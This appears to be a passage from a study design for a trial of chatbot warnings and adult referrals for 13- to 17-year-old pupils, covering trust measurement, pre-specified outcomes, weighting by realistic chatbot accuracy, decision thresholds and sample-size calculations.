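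Researchers would need to test the K-AI Trust scale on several hundred 13- to 17-year-olds before relying on it. Even a good scale should stay a secondary outcome, because a warning can lower trust without helping anyone spot an error. One early question in the Italian study was whether intelligent systems can make mistakes, and a pupil who answers yes may be well informed rather than distrustful. Researchers can measure calibration directly by asking pupils how often the source was right, a simpler question also used in the robot experiment, and comparing their answers with the source's actual accuracy.

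### Deciding in advance what would count

Testing six outcomes for each of two features requires 12 tests. If neither feature had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 46%. Researchers should therefore name one main outcome for each feature before collecting data. For warnings, it should be the number of disputes pupils get right, and for referrals, whether pupils actually contact an adult.

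The experiment makes the chatbot wrong in half the disputes, which isn't realistic, so the results need to be weighted by how often it would be wrong in practice. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot was right in 69% of disputes about physics and 7% of disputes about the class's own syllabus. Suppose a warning cuts acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. In 100 physics disputes, pupils would get about three more right, but they would lose that gain if the warning also cut acceptance of right answers by more than about 4.4 points. In 100 syllabus disputes, they would get about nine more right, and rejecting more right answers could hardly cancel that gain. The same experiment could therefore support warnings for questions about the syllabus but not for questions about physics.

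| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Warnings add at least 3 correct answers per 100 disputes after weighting, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Selective warnings |
| Referrals raise the share of pupils who contact an adult by at least 5 points, without lowering the number of correct answers | Referrals |
| Both features pass, and pupils who saw both do at least as well as those who saw either alone | Both together |
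| The data rule out gains as large as these for both features | Neither |
| Anything else | A larger or better trial |

These thresholds are judgements, but the trial could meet them. With 1,540 pupils and the assumed correlation of 0.3, the estimated effect of warnings in physics disputes would have a margin of error of 2 to 3 correct answers per 100. Detecting a rise in contact from 10% to 15% would take 683 pupils with referrals and 683 without, and the trial has 770 of each. The trial would be less able to show whether warnings and referrals work better together, because that takes about twice as many pupils.

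If pupils who saw a feature do clearly worse on the test a week later, the feature should fail, whatever its other results. A warning should also fail if it reduces acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself favour "neither", because a trial that is too small will often miss a real benefit.
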